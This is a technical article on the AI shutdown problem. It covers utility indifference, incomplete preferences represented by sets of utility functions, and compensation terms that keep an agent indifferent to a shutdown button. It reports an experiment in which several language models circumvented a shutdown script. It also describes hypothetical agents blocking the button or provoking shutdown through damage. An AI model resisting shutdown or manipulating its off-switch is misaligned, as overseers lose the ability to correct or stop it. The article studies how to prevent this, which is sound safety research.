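# Sets of Utility Functions and Indifference to Shutdown

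## The shutdown problem and two ways to lack a preference

The shutdown problem is how to design an artificial agent that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the order, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) presented it in *Corrigibility* as a small formal case of the larger question of how to build AI systems that cooperate when their makers try to correct them. Decision theorists have since taken it up because several of the proposed solutions change the agent's preferences and not its abilities. Two of these solutions, utility indifference and incomplete preferences, aim to give the agent no preference about whether it shuts down, but they define the lack of a preference differently.

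In the standard picture, a shutdown button sends a signal that stops the agent. For simple systems the button is enough. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which doesn't know that people could shut it down and can't stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on them. The problem arises with an agent that knows about the button and could disable it, copy itself to other servers or talk its operators out of pressing it. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and most other goals are also easier to achieve if the agent pursuing them keeps running.

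An agent that does nothing would meet every requirement except competence. Thornley insists on competence because developers may build useful but unsafe agents if the only safe ones are useless. The ban on causing the shutdown order matters because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose to provoke someone into pressing it. They also require, as Thornley does not, that any further agents the system builds obey shutdown commands. *Human Control* (2023) accommodates this requirement by treating the agent's decision to obey as a separate event from the actual shutdown of the system, including its subagents.

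Researchers disagree about how pressing the problem is, though the theoretical difficulty does not depend on tests of existing models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the script between 88% and 95% of the time. When the models were instructed to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply. Thorstad considers this weak evidence about high-stakes situations, which seems right because the models had a task to finish and no sign that stopping mattered, and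 newer models have since replaced all three.

### Preferences, lotteries and expected utility

A trajectory is one possible course of the agent's operation, ending in shutdown. An action seldom determines which trajectory follows, so for the agent each action is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over trajectories based on the agent's own beliefs. In Thornley's forum post, also called *The shutdown problem*, an agent prefers one lottery to another if it would reliably choose the first when offered the two. This definition doesn't involve feelings or desires.

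The usual way to describe such an agent is with a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. For example, a lottery with an even chance of outcomes with utilities 8 and 4 has expected utility 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function.

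One of those axioms, completeness, requires that for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent. Orthodox decision theory assumes this, as Lederman (2023) notes, though economists have doubted it at least since Robert Aumann's work in the 1960s. Rudloff and Ulus (2020), in *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that it may be more realistic to allow for people who can neither say which of two things they prefer nor call them equally desirable.

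### Why complete preferences leave so little room

Soares and colleagues use a three-step model in which the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent is scored on its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and gets a fixed score for shutting down if somebody does. The size of that fixed score affects whether the agent has an incentive to cause or prevent a press.

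An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth $c$, and the agent thinks there is a one-half chance that the button will be pressed. The agent could keep its operators away from the button, which would cut that chance to one tenth but reduce the value of normal operation to 9.9. Leaving the button alone has expected utility $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c$, and interfering has $0.9 \times 9.9 + 0.1c$, so the agent interferes whenever $c$ is below 9.775. Now suppose the agent could also raise the chance of a press to nine tenths, with the same reduction in value. It would do so whenever $c$ is above 10.025. The agent therefore leaves the button alone only if the designers have set $c$ between 9.775 and 10.025, a range 0.25 wide. If interfering reduced the value of normal operation by only 0.01, the range would be ten times narrower, from 9.9775 to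 10.0025.

Soares and colleagues prove the general version. For any action that sacrifices some utility, the agent will take it to make a press less likely if the value of shutdown is low enough, or to make a press more likely if that value is high enough. In their toy model, the designers can avoid both problems by setting the value of shutdown equal to the most the agent could get with the button unpressed. No fixed value will keep a working agent balanced, because the expected value of carrying on changes as the agent learns and acts. If an agent that starts out balanced wins a lottery, it has more to lose from shutdown and therefore a reason to resist it, while a run of bad luck would give it a reason to bring shutdown about.

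Thornley reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximises expected utility. One theorem in the 2024 paper uses six conditions, including transitivity (an agent that ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, ranks X at least as high as Z) and a preference for better chances of a preferred outcome. Under these conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and one that prefers the outcome with the button pressed will try to cause it. This is because interfering with the button only moves probability from one outcome to the other, and an agent that prefers an outcome also prefers more probability on it. The theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing by interfering. A further theorem covers cases where it does give something up. An agent patient enough to sacrifice some utility now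 for more later will, in some cases, sacrifice utility now to manipulate the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it is willing to sacrifice.

The first of these results would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but a useful agent with complete preferences can hardly ever lack such a preference. For example, an agent whose job is to earn money might compare a short trajectory with two long ones, in which it earns one dollar and two dollars. To be useful, it must prefer the two-dollar trajectory to the one-dollar trajectory. If it has no preference between the short trajectory and the one-dollar trajectory, completeness makes it exactly indifferent between them, and by transitivity it must prefer the two-dollar trajectory to the short one. It can therefore lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones.

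The effect grows with the number of things the agent can tell apart. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts, in either a short or a long trajectory, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. That gives 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory. The agent can lack a preference in at most six of them, so it has a preference about how long it runs in at least 30. Thornley concedes that real agents are less tidy than this example, but the argument depends only on a useful agent having many preferences among trajectories of equal length.

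Thorstad objects that the theorem about action applies to an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A dog would rather eat what it has found in the street, but it drops the food when told to. An artificial agent might likewise take a request as evidence that carrying on is dangerous, or might care about doing what people ask. Thornley replies, in effect, that it is hard to train such dispositions reliably and to check that the training worked. Thorstad answers that an agent can be far from perfectly obedient and still heed an emphatic warning. This objection fairly limits what the theorems show about catastrophe, but it does less to weaken the point about completeness. An agent that prefers to stop once asked still has a preference about shutdown, which depends on how it interprets the request. The requirement not to prevent the order also applies before anyone has given it.

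### Indifference and preferential gaps

The argument about the money-earning agent depends on inferring from the agent's lack of preference that it is exactly indifferent. Without completeness, this inference fails, because an agent can lack a preference without being indifferent.

Slightly improving one option distinguishes the two ways to lack a preference. Suppose two accounting firms offer you the same job at the same salary, and you have no preference between them. If one firm then adds a hundred dollars, you take its offer. You were indifferent, meaning that any improvement to either option, however small, would make you prefer that option. Now suppose you are choosing between careers as an accountant and as a clown, an example from Thornley's forum post. At some pair of salaries you may have no preference, and another hundred dollars for the accountant will probably not change that.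 A lack of preference that persists after some improvement or worsening of one option is a preferential gap, and preferences with such gaps are incomplete.

Indifference and preferential gaps can both be defined using the relation "at least as good as". An indifferent agent ranks each option at least as good as the other, while an agent with a preferential gap ranks neither at least as good as the other. A single utility function cannot represent a gap because it assigns each option a number. Either one number is larger or the two are equal, and if they are equal, any increase to one makes it larger.

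With a gap, unlike an exact balance, the agent can lack a preference between the short trajectory and either the one-dollar or the two-dollar trajectory, and still prefer two dollars to one. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post on an online forum, derives the same pattern from behaviour alone. Designers want an agent that will spend resources to get a better outcome while the button stays unpressed, but will spend nothing to switch between pressed and unpressed outcomes in either direction. With enough such outcomes, no complete and transitive ranking fits that behaviour.

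The two posts define a lack of preference slightly differently. On Thornley's definition, the agent sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* defines it as the agent being unwilling to give up either option to gain the other. An agent that chooses at random between two options offered side by side could still refuse to swap one for the other, or it could accept every swap it is offered. Which it does depends on its decision rule, which its preferences alone don't determine.

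### Two proposals and a way to combine them

Utility indifference keeps the single utility function and restores the balance between shutting down and carrying on by adjusting the utility of shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) traces the principle to work by Stuart Armstrong in 2010. When the agent shuts down, it receives the utility it would have expected from carrying on. If carrying on comes to be worth 12 instead of 10, the utility of shutdown rises with it, so the lottery win no longer gives the agent a reason to resist. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) include this in a family of methods for making rewards depend on an event without motivating the agent to change the event's probability. They stress that such methods work even when designers do not otherwise fully understand what the agent's reward implies. The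 adjustment gives up the condition in Thornley's theorems that a preference between two lotteries never depends on which other options are available.

The proposal to use incomplete preferences gives up completeness and replaces indifference with a preferential gap. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four within either length, but would lack a preference in all 36 pairs that mix the two lengths. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward, and language models towards this pattern of preferences.

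Both ideas can apply to the same agent. A common way to represent incomplete preferences is with a set of utility functions, where one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set ranks it at least as high. An agent might have such a set for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that people often judge by several competing utility functions at once, and that forcing them to choose between options they cannot compare makes their choices look irrational to a machine that learns from them. An agent that learned its goals from such people could acquire the whole set. Utility indifference could not then use a single compensatory utility for shutdown, because one function might assign 10 to continuing and another 3. The obvious remedy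 is to give each function its own compensatory utility.

No published work appears to have done this. Benavoli and colleagues come closest. Their paper covers both sets of utility functions and the shutdown problem, but for shutdown they use a single utility function and give the shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other task. This makes the agent prefer to obey rather than have no preference. The similar phrase in the title of Rudloff and Ulus's paper refers to a different idea. In finance, "utility indifference pricing" means finding the price at which an investor is indifferent between buying a claim and not buying it.

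Three questions therefore remain open about an agent whose designers have adjusted every utility function in its set to be indifferent to shutdown. They are whether the agent as a whole is safe to shut down, what decision rule it needs, and whether it does better than an agent whose utility functions disagree about shutdown.

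## Writing the agent's preferences as a set of utility functions

Designers who plan to adjust every utility function in an agent's set first need that set. They may write it themselves or look for one that fits preferences the agent already has, such as those it learned from people. The expected multi-utility theorem, a result from economics, gives the conditions under which a fitting set exists.

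Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the first systematic account of expected utility for agents with incomplete preferences. Aumann looked for a single utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected utility than another whenever the agent prefers the first. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, point out that such a function does not fully describe the preferences, because the agent may either prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility or have a preferential gap between the two. One of Aumann's original theorems was false as stated. In a correction with the same title, Aumann (1964) showed that the theorem holds when finitely many linear functions define the preferences, but otherwise needs a stronger continuity assumption.

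A set of utility functions keeps the information that a single function loses. Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had proved this for finitely many outcomes by 1998. The best-known version is in Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok's *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004).

### The theorem and an example

Let $p$ and $q$ be lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. Write $p \succsim q$ for "$p$ is at least as good as $q$", and $\mathbf{E}_p[u]$ for the expected utility of $p$ under a function $u$. According to the theorem, the relation $\succsim$ satisfies four axioms if and only if there is a nonempty set $U$ of utility functions for which $p \succsim q$ holds exactly when

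$$\mathbf{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbf{E}_q[u] \quad \text{for every member } u \text{ of } U.$$

The axioms are those of ordinary expected utility theory without completeness:

- **Reflexivity:** every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- **Transitivity:** if $p \succsim q$ and $q \succsim r$, then $p \succsim r$.
- **Independence:** for any lottery $r$ and any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1, $p \succsim q$ exactly when $\alpha p + (1-\alpha)r \succsim \alpha q + (1-\alpha)r$.
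- **Continuity:** if $p_n \succsim q_n$ at every step of a sequence, and $p_n$ and $q_n$ approach $p$ and $q$, then $p \succsim q$.

Continuity excludes absolute priorities. Suppose an agent cares first about obeying a shutdown instruction and considers its task only to break ties. It then prefers any extra chance of obeying, however small, to doing its task well. This preference holds as the extra chance shrinks towards zero but reverses at zero, where the options differ only in how well the agent does its task. The theorem therefore does not cover the absolute priority for shutdown that Benavoli and colleagues propose.

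To see how a set works, imagine an agent that writes reports and has two members in its set. The function $u$ puts more weight on thoroughness and $v$ puts more weight on speed. A thorough but late report has utility 10 under $u$ and 4 under $v$, while a short, early report has utility 4 under $u$ and 10 under $v$. The agent might face any of these four lotteries:

| Lottery | Expected utility under $u$ | Expected utility under $v$ |
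|---|---|---|
| A standard report for certain | 7 | 7 |
| An even chance of the thorough or the short report | 7 | 7 |
| The thorough report for certain | 10 | 4 |
| A flawed report for certain | 2 | 3 |

The agent prefers the standard report to the flawed one because the standard report has higher expected utility under both members. It is indifferent between the standard report and the even chance because they have the same expected utility under each member. It has a preferential gap between the standard report and the thorough one because the standard report is better under $v$ and the thorough one is better under $u$. Improving the standard report by 0.1 under both members would make the agent prefer it to the even chance, but the gap with the thorough report would remain until the improvement reached 3. Showing all three relations takes four lotteries, because two lotteries between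 which the agent is indifferent have the same expected utility under every member, so any third lottery compares with both in the same way.

### What Independence commits the agent to

The usual argument for Independence is that a lottery delivers only one of its possible results. If a coin toss will give the agent $r$ on tails whatever it chooses, only the result on heads can matter to its choice. McCarthy and colleagues note that the axiom would be a poor assumption about other kinds of mixture. Few people's preferences among blends of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it, because the drinker gets all the ingredients together.

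Lederman raises a problem that appears only when preferences are incomplete. Suppose a consumer has no preference between keeping what they have and either of two trades: gaining four apples and giving up two oranges, or gaining four oranges and giving up two apples. A coin toss between the trades yields one extra apple and one extra orange on average. If every utility function in the consumer's set is linear and increasing in both fruits, the consumer must prefer the coin toss to keeping what they have, even though it can only end in one of the two trades and they prefer neither. Similarly, the report-writing agent would prefer an even chance of the thorough or the short report to a basic report worth 6 under both of its utility functions, although it prefers neither of the two to the basic report.

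Lederman's alternative axiom, Negative Dominance, forbids this. An agent may prefer one lottery to another only if the agent prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This is hardly controversial for complete preferences, but for incomplete ones it conflicts with Independence, given some natural assumptions about the range of outcomes. Lederman constructs a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and weakens Independence.

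The example is awkward, but the agent isn't clearly making a mistake. The coin toss is worth more in expectation than staying put, however the consumer ends up trading apples against oranges. Designers who use a set of utility functions have to accept this result, because all such representations imply Independence. Some agents that researchers have designed to accept shutdown violate Independence, so no set of this kind can represent their preferences over lotteries.

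### Why the theorem holds

The proof represents preferences geometrically. With $n$ outcomes, a lottery is a list of $n$ probabilities, or a point in $n$-dimensional space, and $p - q$ is the arrow from $q$ to $p$. Mixing both lotteries with a third shortens this arrow without turning it, and by Independence the ranking stays the same. A little algebra shows that moving the arrow elsewhere doesn't change the ranking either. Whether $p$ is at least as good as $q$ therefore depends only on the arrow's direction.

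Now collect all the directions that count as "at least as good":

$$C = \{\lambda(p-q) : \lambda \ge 0,\ p \succsim q\}.$$

This collection is a cone, since it contains every positive multiple of each of its arrows. It is also convex. If $p \succsim q$ and $p' \succsim q'$, then by Independence an even mixture of $p$ and $p'$ is at least as good as an even mixture of $q$ and $p'$, which is at least as good as an even mixture of $q$ and $q'$. By Transitivity, the first mixture is at least as good as the last, so the sum of two arrows in $C$ is also in $C$. Continuity ensures that $C$ contains its boundary.

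Suppose next that $p$ is not at least as good as $q$. The arrow $p - q$ then lies outside $C$. By a standard theorem about convex sets, there is a flat boundary through the origin with all of $C$ on one side and $p - q$ strictly on the other. This boundary is described by a list of $n$ numbers, one for each outcome, which is a utility function. It fits every ranking the agent has, but gives $p$ a lower expected utility than $q$. Repeating this for every such pair produces the set $U$. All members of $U$ agree with every ranking the agent has, and for each ranking the agent lacks, at least one member disagrees.

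If the preferences are complete and the agent is not indifferent between everything, $C$ fills exactly half of the space of possible arrows, so a single boundary is enough and the theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. In *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) observes that most theorems of this type use the same strategy, and that the technical difficulty is proving that $C$ is closed.

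### How far the preferences determine the set

In ordinary expected utility theory, designers can multiply a utility function by any positive number and add any constant without changing the agent's preferences. A set gives them more freedom. They can rescale each member separately, and they can also add any function of the form

$$a_1u_1 + a_2u_2 + \dots + a_ku_k + b,$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are members, the weights $a_i$ are zero or positive, and $b$ is any constant. If every member ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$, so does any such sum. The functions that a set generates in this way, together with their limits, form a closed convex cone. The uniqueness result is that two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they generate the same cone.

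For the report-writing agent, the average $w = (u+v)/2$ gives 7 to each of the thorough, short and standard reports. Adding $w$ to the set doesn't change the agent's preferences. But designers who simplify the set by replacing $u$ and $v$ with $w$ build a different agent, one that is exactly indifferent between the three reports and has no gaps between them.

Because each member can be rescaled, utilities from different members are not comparable. The thorough report has utility 10 under $u$ and the short one has utility 10 under $v$, but multiplying $u$ by a hundred would represent the same preferences. Any procedure that adds up utilities across members, or looks for the member whose utilities differ most between options, therefore depends on scales that the preferences do not determine. If a procedure adjusts members one at a time, two sets that represent the same preferences before the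 adjustment may represent different ones after it, so designers need to check whether their choice of set affects the result.

### Finite and infinite sets

A finite set is practical because designers can list its members and check each one. Some infinite sets can be replaced by finite ones. The set of all weighted averages of $u$ and $v$, for instance, represents the same preferences as $u$ and $v$ alone. But other preferences can only be represented by an infinite set. McCarthy and colleagues describe an ordering in which each option has a position and a level, and one option is at least as good as another when its level is higher by at least the distance between their positions. If the positions lie on a plane, the cone $C$ is round and no finite number of flat boundaries can enclose it exactly, so a finite set could only approximate these preferences.

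Whether the theorem holds also depends on how many possible outcomes there are. Leonetti considers lotteries with finitely many possible results and proves that the theorem holds in general when the set of outcomes is countable, meaning that one could number the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on. With uncountably many outcomes, some preferences satisfy the axioms even though no set of utility functions represents them. Dubra and colleagues avoid this problem by considering a wider class of lotteries over a compact space of outcomes and assuming a stronger form of continuity.

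The restriction is mild for a shutdown agent. Every trajectory ends in shutdown, so if the agent observes and acts in discrete steps, with finitely many possibilities at each step, its trajectories are countable. McCarthy and colleagues show that a countable set of utility functions is then enough to represent its preferences. Trajectories that include exact times or other continuous quantities can be uncountable. But an existence theorem is needed only when starting from an agent's existing preferences. Designers who write the set themselves don't need one, because any nonempty set of utility functions produces preferences that satisfy the axioms.

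### Weak and strict unanimity

The theorem uses weak unanimity, under which an agent prefers $p$ to $q$ when every utility function in the set ranks $p$ at least as high as $q$ and at least one ranks it higher. Under strict unanimity, the agent prefers $p$ only if every function ranks it higher.

The choice between weak and strict unanimity can determine whether an option is acceptable, as an example from *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (Gorno and Rivello, 2020) shows. A consumer has one dollar to spend on two goods and judges bundles by two functions, $q_1 + q_2$ and $q_1 + 2q_2$, where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the quantities. The first good costs a dollar and the second slightly more. Call a bundle acceptable if the consumer prefers no other affordable bundle to it. Spending the whole dollar on the first good is acceptable because $q_1 + q_2$ is higher for this bundle than for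 any other the consumer can afford. It stays acceptable as the price of the second good falls towards a dollar. When the price reaches exactly a dollar, the consumer can buy one unit of either good. $q_1 + q_2$ is the same for both, while $q_1 + 2q_2$ is higher for the second. Under weak unanimity the consumer now prefers the second good, so an arbitrarily small price change has made the original bundle unacceptable. Under strict unanimity it would still be acceptable.

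Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, start from strict preference because it has a clearer meaning in terms of choice. They also cite a 1971 theorem by David Schmeidler that explains why neither definition has every convenient property. Two such properties are that "at least as good" is preserved in limits and that a strict preference is preserved under any sufficiently small change in the options. On a connected space of options, such as the space of lotteries, preferences that have both properties and include at least one strict preference must be complete. Weak unanimity lacks the second property, as the consumer's sudden change of preference illustrates. Karni and Vierø avoid the conflict by redefining "at least as good" so that $f$ is at least as good as $g$ if everything the agent prefers to $f$ it also prefers to $g$.

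Designers can also keep weak unanimity and choose members that never tie when the agent has a strict preference. Gorno (2017) proves in *A strict expected multi-utility theorem* that such a set exists in the setting of Dubra and colleagues. For the report-writing agent, the set could contain $u + \varepsilon v$ and $v + \varepsilon u$ for every small positive $\varepsilon$. This takes infinitely many members. With a single fixed value of $\varepsilon$, such as 0.1, the agent would rank some pairs of lotteries between which it previously had a gap.

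The choice matters more for shutdown than for most applications because utility indifference works by creating exact ties. Under weak unanimity, the agent as a whole can have a preference if even one utility function in the set ranks one option slightly above the other.

### Disagreement in tastes and in beliefs

The theorem takes the probabilities as given, so the utility functions in the set can differ only in the values they assign to outcomes. Economists call this incompleteness in tastes. Karni and Vierø give the example of a patient choosing between two treatments, one offering 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life and the other 15 more years at 90 percent. The patient may know exactly what each treatment would do and still have no preference.

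An agent may also be unsure how likely events are. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) traces the standard model of this uncertainty to Truman Bewley, who applied the unanimity rule to a set of probability distributions instead of a set of utility functions. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) combines the two approaches by using a set of pairs, each consisting of a probability distribution and a utility function. The agent prefers one option to another when it has higher expected utility under every pair. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) gives axioms for the case in which the agent is indecisive only in its tastes.

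Karni and Vierø's measures could help designers tell which kind of disagreement an agent has. To measure belief incompleteness, they compare a bet on an event with lotteries that have the same two prizes and known odds. Suppose an agent has no preference between a bet that pays a prize if someone presses the shutdown button today and a lottery that pays the same prize with any probability from 20% to 60%. The width of that range, 0.4, measures the incompleteness of its beliefs about the button. Tastes do not affect the result, because the bet and the lotteries have the same prizes. To measure taste incompleteness, they compare a lottery with known odds to sure amounts of money and take the width of the range of amounts over which the agent has no preference.

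Karni and Vierø describe an experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl in which subjects chose between a bet and lotteries with the same prizes, or asked for an even mixture of the two. About half of the subjects chose the mixture several times but sometimes would not pay to keep it, which is consistent with incomplete preferences.

Disagreement in beliefs adds work for a designer who intends to use utility indifference. The compensation for shutdown has to equal the expected value of carrying on, which depends on probabilities as well as goals. If carrying on is worth 10 when a project succeeds and nothing when it fails, its expected value is 3 at a success probability of 0.3 and 8 at a probability of 0.8, so two members with identical goals but different probabilities would need different compensation. Two utility functions and two probability distributions can form four pairs, each with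 its own compensation. A single probability distribution is easier to work with, but imposing one on an agent that has no good basis for it only hides the uncertainty.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem describes which options the agent prefers, but gives no rule for choosing between options the agent cannot compare. The report-writing agent might choose between the standard report and the thorough one at random, keep to a default or always pick the thorough one, and its set of utility functions would be the same in each case. Economists also use such sets to describe agents with complete preferences. In the cautious expected utility model, which *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) summarises, the agent finds the sure amount that each utility function in the set treats as equivalent to a lottery. It values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts, so it can compare any two lotteries.

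The theorem also doesn't show that the members exist as separate parts of the agent. Economists interpret them in several ways. Leonetti suggests that they may represent tastes the agent thinks it could have in future, or the separate people who make up a collective decision-maker. *Revealed Convex Preference* treats them as functions the agent finds plausible as descriptions of its own preferences. The mathematics fits all of these interpretations because it concerns only the resulting preferences. Those preferences don't even determine how many members the set has, since by the uniqueness result $\{u, v\}$ and $\{u, v, w\}$ produce the same preferences.

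This makes little practical difference for an agent that explicitly calculates with a list of utility functions, because its designers can find and change each function. But a trained neural network's choices might satisfy all four axioms without anything inside the network corresponding to $u$ or $v$. Its designers would then have no utility functions to edit, so they would have to work out the adjusted preferences separately and train the network to have them.

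## Making one utility function indifferent to shutdown

Designers need a method that works on one utility function before they can adjust every function in a set. A fixed score for shutdown keeps the agent indifferent only until its prospects change, so the method has to recalculate the score when they do. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced such a method, using the example of an AI whose goals nobody fully understands, watched by a person holding a detonator. If the AI cares whether the explosives go off, its plans will include taking control of the detonator. Armstrong proposed changing only the AI's utility function, and only so that the explosion has the same expected value as no explosion. Designers can do this without understanding the function, because the correction only adds and subtracts expected values that the AI can calculate.

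### The compensation term

Soares and colleagues adapt this idea to their three-step model, in which the agent acts both before and after a possible press. Let $a$ be its first act, $u$ its normal utility function and $s$ a function that rewards shutting down properly. The adjusted utility is $u$ if nobody presses the button and $s + \theta(a)$ if somebody does, where the compensation term is

$$\theta(a) = \mathbf{E}[u \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - \mathbf{E}[s \mid \text{pressed}; a].$$

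The first part adds the utility the agent would have expected from carrying on, so it has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down, so it has no reason to get the button pressed. Since $\theta(a)$ doesn't depend on the agent's second act, it is constant once somebody has pressed the button, and the agent then shuts down just as it would if $s$ were its only utility function.

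To see what the adjustment does to the first act, let $p(a)$ be the chance of a press after $a$. The expected adjusted utility is

$$p(a)\big(\mathbf{E}[s \mid \text{pressed}; a] + \theta(a)\big) + (1-p(a))\,\mathbf{E}[u \mid \text{not pressed}; a].$$

Substituting for $\theta(a)$ cancels the shutdown utility. What remains is $p(a)$ times $\mathbf{E}[u \mid \text{not pressed}; a]$ plus $1-p(a)$ times the same quantity, so the total is simply

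$$\mathbf{E}[u \mid \text{not pressed}; a].$$

The agent now ranks its acts by how well they would turn out if nobody pressed the button, regardless of how likely a press is.

Suppose the agent can leave the button alone or block access to it, and that shutdown is worth 0:

| Act | Chance of a press | Value if not pressed | Unadjusted expected value | Compensation | Adjusted expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
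| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Block the button | 0.1 | 9 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |

The adjustment stops the agent from blocking the button. Without it, the agent would block the button because it values a much better chance of carrying on more than the one unit it loses by blocking.

The formula breaks down if the agent is certain that somebody will press the button, because calculating the expected value given no press then involves dividing zero by zero. Armstrong foresaw this in 2010 and recommended making the agent indifferent to a random physical event, such as a quantum measurement, whose probability never changes. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes a button that sends its signal along a wire, where a random event has a tiny chance of blocking it. The agent is compensated as if the signal had been blocked. This always remains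 possible, but it is so unlikely that the shutdown nearly always works. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, encountered the problem in simulations, where the agent could often predict a press with certainty, which left the 2015 compensation undefined. When the simulator used zero for the undefined value, the agent went back to interfering with the button.

### Constant or recomputed compensation

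A designer could avoid recalculating the compensation by using the same amount for every act. But the agent would then have an ordinary utility function with a fixed score for shutdown, so it would be indifferent only when the expected utility of carrying on equalled that score.

Holtman uses a simulated car factory to show how precisely the rewards must be set to make an agent indifferent to a button press. The button changes the agent's goal instead of stopping it, but the incentives are the same. The agent can divert a tenth of its production to lobbying for an earlier or later press. Before the press, it gets 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. Afterwards, it gets −2 for each petrol car, and Holtman tried seven values for each electric car. The agent lobbied for a later press when this value was below 2, for an earlier press when it was above 2, and not at all when it was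 exactly 2.

Recomputing the compensation for each act makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, however much carrying on is worth, but the agent then no longer satisfies Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries. Unlike an ordinary expected value, an expected value given that the button isn't pressed is not linear in the probabilities, because calculating it means dividing by the probability of no press, which differs between acts.

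The button example is enough to produce a reversal. Suppose the agent has to choose before a coin toss. On heads its choice takes effect as before. On tails the project fails, nobody presses the button and the result is worth 0, whatever the agent chose. The adjusted values are now

$$\text{leave: } \frac{0.25 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0}{0.25 + 0.5} \approx 3.33, \qquad \text{block: } \frac{0.45 \times 9 + 0.5 \times 0}{0.45 + 0.5} \approx 4.26.$$

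The agent preferred leaving the button alone by 10 to 9, but it now prefers to block it, although the only change is a possible failure it can't affect. This violates Independence, which the expected multi-utility theorem assumes, so a function adjusted in this way can't be a member of the sets the theorem describes.

Armstrong's original method calculates a separate compensation for each possible history up to the random event, instead of one for each act. In the coin example, the compensation after heads is 10 if the agent left the button alone and 9 if it blocked the button. Before the toss, these acts are worth 5 and 4.5, so their order doesn't change. Each complete history has a fixed utility, so the result is an ordinary utility function that satisfies Independence.

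The drawback is that the fixed utilities depend on an estimate of what would happen after the event, and if that estimate is wrong, the indifference is no longer exact. Somebody also has to sort the possible histories. Armstrong doubts that people could do this and considers it risky to leave to the AI. This problem is smaller if the AI starts with rough groups of histories and divides them later, which it can do without invalidating its earlier calculations. But the proof requires the event to be independent of everything before it, and a person's decision to press a button, unlike a quantum measurement, doesn't meet that condition.

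### Managing the news

More troublingly, indifference can give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected value is 5. But it could also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press would be 10. The agent would receive that same value if it were shut down, so it builds the arm, which can't change the coin but makes tails worth as much to the agent as heads.

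An agent like this would accept gambles it was very unlikely to win, as long as losing led to shutdown. If it couldn't reach the button itself, it might commit to doing damage after every setback so that people would press the button. It would also try to stop people from shutting it down after good news. This is why it blocked the button in the coin-toss example, where people could press it only after heads.

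Soares and colleagues compare this to a standard criticism of evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that the agent would find it the best news to have chosen. They suggest, without working it out, that the agent should reason counterfactually. After the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent would ask what it would have received if the arm had failed. It would have received nothing, so it would not gain by building the arm.

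Holtman's variant puts a version of this into practice. It calculates the compensation from the state of the world $x$ at the moment of pressing:

$$f(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $V_N(x)$ is what an agent with the normal goal could still achieve from that state, and $V_S(x)$ is what an agent with the shutdown goal could achieve. By then the gamble has been decided, so the agent still bears any loss. Holtman simulated a gamble that doubled one step's production if the agent won and reduced it to zero if the agent lost. An arm pressed the button after a loss. An agent with the 2015 compensation took the gamble at every probability of winning tested, from 0.3 to 0.7. Holtman's agent refused it at 0.3 and 0.4, was indifferent at the fair odds of 0.5, and accepted it above that.

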